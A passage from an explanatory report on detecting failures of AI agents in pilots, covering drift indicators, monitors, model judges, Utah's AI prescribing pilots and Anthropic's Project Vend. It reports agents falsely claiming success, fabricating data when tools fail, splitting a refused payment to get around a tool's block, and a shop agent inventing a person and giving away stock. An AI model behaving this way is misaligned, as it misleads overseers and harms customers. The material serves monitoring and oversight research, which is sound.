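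A pilot with few agents can also miss behaviour that appears only in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely models were to choose each of two words after every possible short history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred the first, but groups of six or more came to favour the second, a reversal that a pilot with five agents would have missed. In another case, with QwQ-32B, results kept changing with group size up to about 10,000 agents. Small groups often settle on whichever word happens to lead early, while large ones reliably follow the tendency built into the model. A company could therefore see harmless variety in ten small pilots, then the same bad convention everywhere after full deployment.

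An agent's behaviour can depend on how many contacts it has, even when the same proportion of them act. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Agents that saw 2 of their 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. Agents that saw 20 of 100 contacts share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed, but predictions based on testing single agents with the right numbers of contacts closely matched the full simulations.

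Before expanding a pilot, a company can use this by showing one agent the situations that wide use would create, such as a notebook with entries from 100 colleagues instead of three, and measuring how its decisions change. It can also change the model for only some agents in a group. *BazaarBench* (2026) does this in a simulated resale market, switching 20 of 100 agents to a different model while the other 80 keep the old one. All 100 continue from the same saved state. Both methods depend on knowing what the agents respond to. Baumann and Starnini tested one small model without memory that received only the post and the two counts, whereas a refund agent also reads customers' messages and its own notes.

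## Experiments on indicators: which signals catch which failures

A team comparing an agent with a baseline first has to decide what to measure. Indicators can track the outcome of a run, the agent's tool use, the content it reads and writes, the resources it uses, or the corrections people make. Researchers have tested many indicators on runs whose true results they knew, and even the best caught some kinds of failure but almost entirely missed others.

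### Five kinds of indicator

An outcome indicator can compare two versions of an agent on the same requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, uses the share of requests on which the versions choose different types of outcome:

D = requests with a different outcome / all requests

If the shop replays 500 old claims after a model update, and the new version makes a different choice between paying, refusing and escalating in 20 of them, D is 4%. Someone then has to read those 20, because the new outcomes may be better. D does not change if the agent pays $90 where it used to pay $40, since both count as payments.

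For the choice of tools, a team can compare each tool's share of calls in the baseline, p, with its share now, q:

distance = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all tools

The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tested a more elaborate measure of this kind on a scripted agent that never used a forbidden tool. Over 200 steps, tools close to the limit of the agent's permissions rose from 20% of calls to 75%, and safe tools fell from 75% to 15%. The count of rule violations stayed at zero, while the drift measure raised an alarm after about 126 steps. Because the tool choices were scripted, this delay is weak evidence of how quickly the measure would detect drift in real agents.

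To compare the order of calls, *Agent Drift* uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose a normal refund has four calls: identity check, policy lookup, payment and confirmation. Skipping the identity check is one edit, which divided by four calls gives 0.25. Looking up the policy before checking the identity takes two edits, or 0.5, so this harmless reordering scores twice as high as the dangerous omission.

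A simple rule is enough to detect retries. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, flags a run when any sequence of three commands occurs at least three times. The rule caught every task on which Gemini failed to submit a fix in all five attempts, and it raised no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5.

A team can also count how often an agent responds to errors. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful coding runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. A team can identify that point only in hindsight, so a live version of this indicator would distinguish successful runs from failed ones less well.

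The relevant measure is the share of refused calls that the agent follows with another attempt at the same result within, say, five steps. For example, the payment tool might reject a payment of $120, and the agent might then send two payments of $60. Each smaller payment looks normal, so someone has to define what counts as the same result.

A content indicator can check whether the agent's figures have a source. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, requires every sum of money in a reply to match a tool result or follow from tool results by arithmetic. The share of unsupported figures is then

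unsupported figures / all figures in the reply

To monitor resource use, a team can measure how many standard deviations a run's length is from the mean, (x − mean) / standard deviation. If refunds take 3,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 500, a run of 4,500 tokens scores 3.

The rate of human corrections is the number of corrected runs divided by the number of runs that people read. If staff read 100 of 200 runs and correct four, the rate is 4%, not 2%. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, separates corrections of the approach, outright rejections, reports that something still fails, and interruptions. A team that counts only the most drastic reaction will miss many problems. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, developers took over from the agent most often when it did more than they had asked, but only in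 13% of those cases.

### Scoring an indicator

Most of these experiments report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen good run. For example, if two failed runs score 9 and 4, and three good runs score 7, 3 and 2, there are six ways to pair a failed run with a good one. The failed run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the indicator ranks runs no better than chance, and 1 means every failed run scores above every good one.

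AUROC does not depend on how common failures are or on where a team sets the alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing indicators but not enough for choosing an alarm. When Dubey applied a monitor to another project's runs, its AUROC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures.

An indicator should also do better than a rule that ignores what the agent wrote. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested this on 660 runs of an agent serving simulated airline and shop customers. The number of steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.551 for a measure of how far the text differed from that of successful runs. Run length alone worked for airline tasks (0.740) but not for shop tasks (0.456), where failed runs were slightly shorter. *Confident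 and Wrong* also found that wrong fixes submitted with confidence were associated with shorter runs. A team therefore has to check in its own data whether longer runs are more likely to fail.

The agent's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before each action, performed best in the same test, with a score of 0.787. A company that rents a model through a supplier's interface normally can't read these activations.

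### Monitors that learn from healthy runs

Dubey collected 2,823 runs with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three agent frameworks. (The paper gives the number of runs that used real tools as 770 in one place and as all of them in another.) Dubey deliberately caused the failures in most of the tests. Dubey trained the main monitor only on healthy runs. It learns to predict features of the agent's next step, such as its wording, tool choice and duration, and CUSUM adds up the prediction errors.

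Across nine collections of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops and 17% to 100% of cascading tool errors. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five collections that contained them. No monitor that looked for surprising steps caught slow changes of goal. The monitor did badly when tools returned irrelevant documents (0% to 20%) or malformed data (5% to 50%), because the agent often behaved normally while working with bad information. Adding features that compare a tool's results with the request raised detection of these content failures from 27% to 58%.

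Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, made different mistakes from the monitor. It caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It recognised all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the runs with corrupted context. The monitor caught all of those corrupted runs. The two are therefore more useful together than their separate scores suggest.

The monitor needs time to add up evidence. In the other project's data, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which explains much of the poor detection there. A refund takes only a few steps, so this method is unlikely to help a shop much within a single run.

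The monitor also needs retraining when the agent's model changes. Dubey trained it on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After retraining on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. If a supplier replaces the refund agent's model overnight, the monitor may therefore stop working just when the shop most needs it. Retraining takes under two seconds of computing, but staff first have to identify healthy runs from the new model.

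A monitor can become less reliable when the agent's conversation partner changes. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer but kept the same agent, the AUROC of their text measure fell from 0.805 to 0.547. The AUROC of their measure based on internal activations hardly changed.

Natural failures were harder to detect than injected ones. In 30 runs at a setting that makes answers more random, Dubey found 11 natural failures: seven in which the agent stopped without an answer, three invented counts and one answer that mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the invented counts and, overall, ranked the failures as less suspicious than the healthy runs. A five-line program caught all seven silent stops, with no false alarms, by checking whether the last step was empty or contained only a tool call.

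### Recomputing the result

For some tasks, software can calculate the right answer from the tool results the agent received. Dubey wrote one check that recomputes the total an agent reports and another that confirms the agent made every required call. On the same 120 runs, of which 63 were healthy, the first check caught 60% of failures. The two together caught 96% and flagged none of the healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs, or 17%.

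Dubey designed the checks by looking at failures in those same runs, so the comparison favours them. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% and 93%, with no false positives out of 64. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4.6%, or about nine false alarms a day in a shop that handles 200 refunds a day. Another check tests whether a tool's reply has a form that the tool can produce. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step.

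These checks need no retraining when the model changes. Applied unchanged to Llama 3.1 8B, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten healthy runs. However, they need a task with a computable answer. The refund shop could compare each payment with the price on the order and confirm the identity check, but it could not compute whether a customer broke the kettle. If the order record itself contains a plausible but wrong price, a payment that matches it will pass the check, and the shop needs another source to find the error.

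Such records are especially dangerous because agents tend to accept them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with faulty tools ended with the agent confidently making up information. The rate rose to 38% when tools returned partial data, but agents mostly admitted failure after outright denials. An indicator that counts error messages therefore detects the failures that agents are most likely to report anyway.

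Detecting a problem does not ensure that the agent acts on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied tools that return a wrong result without an error. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74% of runs, and model judges or warnings barely reduced this rate. Agents repeated the suspect figure in 64% of runs with a warning and in 77% of runs that a judge had flagged. The paper's remedy is to have the software around the agent control what happens to a failed result.

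Dubey instead returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step for the agent to retry. Retrying without feedback fixed 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, and adding the recomputed values did no better, at 36%. More than half of the failures remained even with the best feedback, so for refunds the shop should block the payment until the check passes.

### Model judges and false reports of success

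An agent that wrongly reports success leaves no error for a monitor to count. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming success when the database showed otherwise.

Advani trained a low-compute detector on the frequencies of words and word pairs in runs with known outcomes. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false reports, and half of the runs it flagged were false reports. This 50% precision applies when about 7% of runs are false reports, and it would be lower if they were rarer. The strongest model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13% of them when it flagged the same share of runs.

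Comparing 72% with 13% exaggerates the gap because the two methods were tested on different sets of runs. Almost half of the runs in the judge's set were false reports, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could have found little more than a fifth of the false reports. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the proportion of false reports. The detector reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, and the best judge reached 0.64. The detector had also learned from labelled examples, while the judges had only instructions.

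Advani labelled false reports by the wording of the agent's closing message, so the detector could have just learned the labelling rule. But removing the closing message from its input hardly reduced its accuracy. In a second set of tasks, the agent recorded success or failure in a database field and the detector saw only the sequence of calls. The detector scored 0.95 on these tasks, and the best judge scored 0.54.

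The judges mistook confident language for completed work. They rated runs in which the agent admitted failure lower than runs in which it falsely claimed success. Giving them the full task specification did not help. Newer judges may do better, and a judge that can query the database has an easier task than one that reads only the log.

Naagarajan and Streif found the opposite error in a judge built on Mistral 24B, which labelled 99% of runs as failures. Its AUROC was 0.433, no better than chance, but a team that measured only how many failures it caught would have thought it excellent.

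The lightweight detector also needs recalibration. Its simplest version had an AUROC of 0.69 when trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. The same examples made a more flexible version worse, probably because it overfitted them. A pilot with few labelled runs should therefore start with the simplest version.

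### When the judge changes

If the average score a judge gives an agent falls, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current judge scores one of these items again after every five new ones. The agent cannot affect these items and the human scores are fixed, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

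Li's monitor runs one e-process on new work and another on the gap. It attributes the problem to the judge if the gap alarm goes off first, or within a waiting period after the quality alarm. If only the quality alarm goes off, it attributes the problem to the product. Li tested the monitor on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, not on agent runs. Each test stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300.

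One change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored more generously. With 200 fixed items, the monitor detected the new judge in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because a generous judge cannot trigger an alarm for falling quality. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores of unchanged work. With a waiting period of 300 items, Li's rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of answers and all 120 streams of summaries. The median delay for answers was 370 items, which would be just under two days for the refund shop.

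Using too few fixed items can be worse than a longer delay. With 50 fixed items and one repeat score after every 20 new items, the monitor wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 streams of answers. A team that trusted this result would replace a healthy agent with an older version.

Li also measured how often rolling z-tests raised false alarms. On streams in which nothing changed, they did so in 75% of cases for answers and 67% for summaries. The e-process raised false alarms in 3% of cases for each.

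The full arrangement cost 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. Of that 0.64, roughly 0.13 went to a cheap judge that read everything, 0.30 to the strong judge's sample of new work, and 0.20 to the fixed items. The full arrangement detected real drops in quality in 41 of 60 streams of answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries. A version that cost 0.21 times as much as full scoring by the strong judge missed most drops.

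Updating an LLM judge can change how it ranks items as well as its average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient but mostly kept the proposals in the same order, so a team could correct its scores with a simple adjustment. The new Mistral version gave an identical score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem with the scores.

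Zhang and Yang recommend collecting about 200 test scores before a team adopts a new judge. If the new judge's scores are only shifted up or down, the team can recalibrate. If the judge ranks items differently, the team has to score the old items again, and if it no longer distinguishes good from bad, the team should not use it. Li's average gap could miss this last failure if scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low, so the shop should also look at the spread of scores on its fixed items.

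*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge may stop agreeing with people because users, policies or cases have changed. Fixed items cannot reveal this because they represent the old cases, so the shop also has to have staff grade a few recent refunds and compare their grades with the judge's.

### Averages that hide local faults

In another experiment, Li lowered quality in only one topic and on one criterion. When the fault was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates. Monitoring each topic separately detected it in half of the streams when the strong judge evaluated 20% of the items, and in about 72% when it evaluated 30%.

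The same can happen to the refund shop. Suppose it handles ten claims a day in each of 20 product groups, and staff correct 2% of them. If the error rate for kettles rises to 20%, total corrections rise only from 4 to 5.8 a day, and an alarm set at ten total corrections a day takes 14 days on average to detect the fault. An alarm set at four corrections a day in any one group takes seven days on average, and false alarms come about every 880 days instead of every 120.

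Combining several indicators into one number can hide a fault in the same way. The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* combines 12 measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the first 20 interactions:

index = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

Each of the four terms is the average of three measures. Response consistency covers the similarity of answers, the stability of the reasoning and the accuracy of the agent's confidence. Tool use covers the agent's choice of tools, their order and the values it passes to them. Coordination covers how often agents agree, how many messages they need to hand over work and whether they keep to their roles. Behavioural boundaries cover the length of answers, new kinds of error and the rate of human intervention. An alarm goes off when the index, calculated over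 windows of 50 interactions, stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

If an agent's use of tools changed completely and everything else stayed the same, the index would be 0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. The alarm requires a value below 0.75, so it would not go off. The rate of human intervention, which the paper calls the ultimate indicator of drift, counts for less than 7% of the index. A team could use the 12 measures as a checklist, but it should give each its own alarm.

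The paper simulates all 847 workflows and the labels for correct answers, so its results do not measure how often real agents drift. Its findings that nearly half of agents drift from their original task by 600 interactions and that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% follow from the simulation's assumptions. The paper's limitations section mentions financial services data and observation periods of up to 18 months, but the description of its method covers only simulated work. The paper also reports that drifting workflows need about three times as many human interventions, but this is partly circular because the index that identifies drifting workflows includes human interventions.

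### Early warning in long conversations

The index weights consistent responses most heavily, but an agent can be consistently wrong. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock and similar records. Each turn changed the record and included a question with an exact answer. A separate program tracked the correct state throughout.

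When the full conversation was their only record, all three models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% at the start to 8% in the last 20 turns, while the similarity score for its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and the logical coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model had adopted a wrong state and reasoned from it in the same way each time. The coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* similarly produced much the same wrong fix in five separate attempts.

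Şenol then tested whether any indicator gave an early warning. To pass, an indicator had to raise an alarm before a monitor with access to the correct answers did, keep false alarms under control, and do both across models. None passed. Among conversations where both alarms went off, the coherence alarm came first in three of five for GPT-4o mini, and in zero of two and one of seven for the other two models.

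One reason is that accuracy began to fall at the first turn, before any detector had a healthy baseline. Another is that a single conversation contains little data. In simulations with a baseline accuracy of 80%, detectors found a drop reliably within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced the smallest drop they could reliably detect to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. Pooling is compatible with Li's warning about averages, because a team can pool many conversations of the same kind while keeping different kinds apart.

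The models were small and fairly old, and stronger ones may keep track of the state for longer. Prevention worked much better than detection in this experiment. When the program supplied the correct current state at each turn instead of the conversation history, accuracy from turn 21 onwards was between 65% and 71%. Similarly, a refund agent can read the amount already paid from the payment system at each step instead of relying on its own earlier messages.

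### Failure types and indicators

| Failure | Indicators that caught it | Indicators that missed it or did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated commands | Three-command rule in *Confident and Wrong*; Dubey's monitor (48–100%) | Check on the form of tool replies (44%) |
| Agent stops without an answer | Check of the last step (7 of 7) | Monitors trained on healthy runs |
| Wrong total or missing required call | Recomputation with a check of required calls (93% on new runs) | Monitor trained on healthy runs (54% on the first set) |
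| Abrupt change of goal | Model judge (21 of 21); monitor (66–86% in four of five collections) | Check on the form of tool replies |
| Slow change of goal | None reliably | Monitors that look for surprising steps |
| Corrupted context | Monitor (all cases in one collection); check on the form of tool replies (46%) | Model judge (18%) |
| Plausible but wrong source data | Comparison with another source | Any indicator that reads only the log |
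| False report of success | Advani's trained text detector (AUROC 0.83) | Model judges that read only the log (0.64 at best) |
| Shift towards riskier permitted tools | Drift measure based on tool choice | Count of rule violations |
| Fault in one topic | Separate monitoring by topic | Average over all topics |
| Changed judge | Li's fixed items with human scores | The judge's average score on new work |
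| Consistent errors in a long conversation | Known correct answers, pooled over several conversations | Similarity and coherence of answers |

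## Observation of staged pilots

Outside the laboratory, people have to judge an agent's work case by case while customers or patients depend on it. Utah has published the terms and some early results of pilots in which AI systems prescribe medicine, and Anthropic has described two phases of a shop run by its model Claude.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

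Doctronic was the first company to get such an agreement. Its system, which went live in January 2026, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

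Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric renewals, such as common antidepressants. Nolla Health's goes further, because its system diagnoses acne from photographs and writes new prescriptions, though only for eight creams and gels. It began on October 5, 2026. All three pilots reduce supervision in steps:

| Pilot | A doctor approves before the pharmacy gets it | Doctors review every case afterwards | Later checks | Condition for moving on |
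|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Approval by the state office |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98% agreement with doctors, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

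A hard stop is a fact that must end the automated process, such as pregnancy or severe acne. The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Nolla's patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Other accounts differ slightly. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, put the group that doctors review afterwards at about 500 patients.

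Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaints or harm it learns of. In later stages, it must also report how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back, so someone outside the company has a chance to catch an error. Doctronic also promised to have a model judge read every conversation.

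### What the doctors found

In May 2026, Utah published results for Doctronic's first five months. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal for 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctors accepted 91% of the recommendations, or about 66 of the 72. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 31% of the escalations, or about nine of the 28, overly cautious.

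A second doctor then looked at the renewals that the first had not accepted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases, which leaves about two recommendations in 72 that neither accepted. However, a second review of only the disputed cases can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. To find out whether the first doctors were sometimes too generous, Doctronic would also have to send a sample of accepted renewals to a second doctor.

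The State of Utah reported in *Healthcare AI*, slides it showed to its medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a fairer standard than 100% agreement, since doctors reach different decisions about the same patient. But the reviewers based their judgment on the information the system had gathered. If it never asked about dizziness, the doctor reading the log would not know that the patient had fallen twice that month. Only later contact with the patient could reveal such an error.

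The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. If they had reviewed 100 recommendations, a 91% agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which addresses one of health law scholar Michelle Mello's objections, as Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

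About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and doctors as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits, because most measurements of them belong to later stages.

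After seven months, the pilot was still at the stage where a clinician had to authorise every renewal, so its clean safety record reflects the combined performance of the system and the clinician.

### What the pass marks can establish

Nolla's pilot is too new to have published results, but its stages already determine how much a good result could prove. If doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 3%. If they still find none after 500 patients, the bound is 0.6%, as long as the system hasn't changed and the doctors recognise every error.

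Whether a 0.6% error rate is acceptable depends on the drug. The most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling. Doctronic's list also includes blood thinners, for which six wrong decisions per 1,000 patients would be much more serious.

Nolla can also move to the next stage with 95% agreement, which means doctors may have disagreed with the system about five of the first 100 patients. The upper bound on the true disagreement rate is then about 10%. Some of those disagreements will be matters of preference, such as which of two similar creams to try first, but someone has to read them to find out which ones are.

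The rule about hard stops is stricter, but the evidence behind it may be thinner than the number of patients suggests. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition that should stop the process. The first 100 patients then include only about ten such cases, and catching all ten is compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. After 500 patients, even if the system has caught all 50 cases, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Prepared test cases can easily supply hundreds more, but neither they nor a doctor who reads only the form can show how often real patients leave a pregnancy off it.

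Legion's pass marks have a different weakness. To get more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, the company can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% about 13% of the time, so the test distinguishes these two fairly well. But Doctronic's reviewers disagreed with its system 9% of the time. If doctors reviewing psychiatric renewals disagreed with each other that often, a competent doctor would have almost no chance of passing, and a company could pass only if its reviewers became more lenient. Psychiatric renewals may well be more uniform than Doctronic's mix, and the state could check this by having two doctors review the same requests independently.

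### Changes while the pilots ran

Doctronic's original agreement let the system advance after 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. With about 190 drugs on the list, that averages little more than one patient per drug, and a few popular drugs would account for most cases. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance. A clean record then gives an upper bound of 1.2% for each group, and good results for allergy tablets can no longer hide bad ones for heart medicines. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and tightened the requirements for sharing records with a patient's other doctors.

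Some of these changes came amid outside pressure. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state refused but set up a joint working group. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

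The system itself may also change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its escalations overly cautious. This may well help patients, but the 91% agreement rate applies to the cautious version. If tuning moves ten borderline cases per 100 from doctor review to automatic renewal, the earlier reviews provide the least evidence about those ten. Mello uses the term "scope creep" for the wider problem that a vendor can substantially change a system after an organisation has accepted it, without the scrutiny that the first version received.

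In pilots that start new treatments, such as the one for acne, Utah requires the company to report a serious adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. Doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. The rule works only if someone connects the event with the prescription, which is harder when a chronic illness slowly worsens than when a patient develops an allergic rash.

### Project Vend

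Utah's systems choose among a few permitted actions. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave an agent much more freedom. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It looked for suppliers, set prices, kept notes and answered customers on the office messaging system, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

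The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Customers talked the agent into discount codes and free items. After one asked for a tungsten cube, the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them below cost. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

An employee pointed out that a staff discount makes little sense when nearly all the customers are staff. The agent agreed and said it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again. Because the agent did not follow its sensible plan, a monitor that scored only its plans would have missed the losses.

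The strangest episode began on March 31, 2025, when the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people objected, it sent several messages to Anthropic's security staff. It then wrongly decided that somebody had modified it as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic could not say what had triggered the episode. People noticed the behaviour because they were talking to the agent. A daily check of the shop's balance would have shown the loss on the cubes but not this behaviour.

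In the next phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent got better tools for tracking customers and stock, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. The model, tools and procedures all changed, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, but Anthropic thought the required checks were among the most useful changes.

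Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A team that tracked only discounts would have thought the new agent a success. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite the new agent. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging unprompted messages about "eternal transcendence", which staff found in the morning.

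People still caught the most serious mistakes. The agent was ready to agree to a fixed price for a large onion delivery months ahead, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, it offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Few teams would have thought beforehand to use such failures of legal knowledge and judgment as indicators.

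When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, journalists persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and the machine lost hundreds of dollars. The journalists were trying to break it, so the result is a poor guide to how it would do in an ordinary office, but it does show how much a pilot's financial result can depend on its customers. All the models in these trials are now old, and newer ones might run the shop better.

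### Waymo's longer expansion

Waymo's expansion shows what years of staged exposure can establish, although driverless cars are not language-model agents. The company first tested its cars with a safety driver, then without one in a small area near Phoenix, and opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. It added cities one by one. Employees rode on freeways before the company offered freeway trips to the public in November 2025.

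In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported in November 2026. That is far more evidence than any agent pilot has, but it is still limited for deaths, the rarest harm. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

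On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to run on city streets. A service can have a low crash rate over all miles and still fail in this way on one kind of road. Because freeways and streets had separate permissions, the company and the state could stop freeway driving without stopping the whole service.

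### Live tests under other regulators

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority supports firms that try AI systems on real customers. In December 2025 it named the first participants in its AI Live Testing scheme, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The scheme accepts firms that are close to launching a product, so its results will come from relatively well-prepared companies.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world outside an official test environment. A test may last six months and be extended once by six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition protects participants, but it also excludes irreversible decisions, which might be the ones a company most needs evidence about.

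### What a pilot cannot show

The people in a pilot differ from later users, so an agent can look better or worse in the pilot than it will be in wide use. Nolla's patients are adults with mild or moderate acne who chose an app and pay about $5 a month for it. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, but the first 500 adults will provide almost no evidence about teenagers, who may describe their symptoms differently or have a parent fill in the form. In Project Vend, the customers knew a lot about language models and enjoyed testing their limits, which probably brought out more failures than an ordinary office would have.

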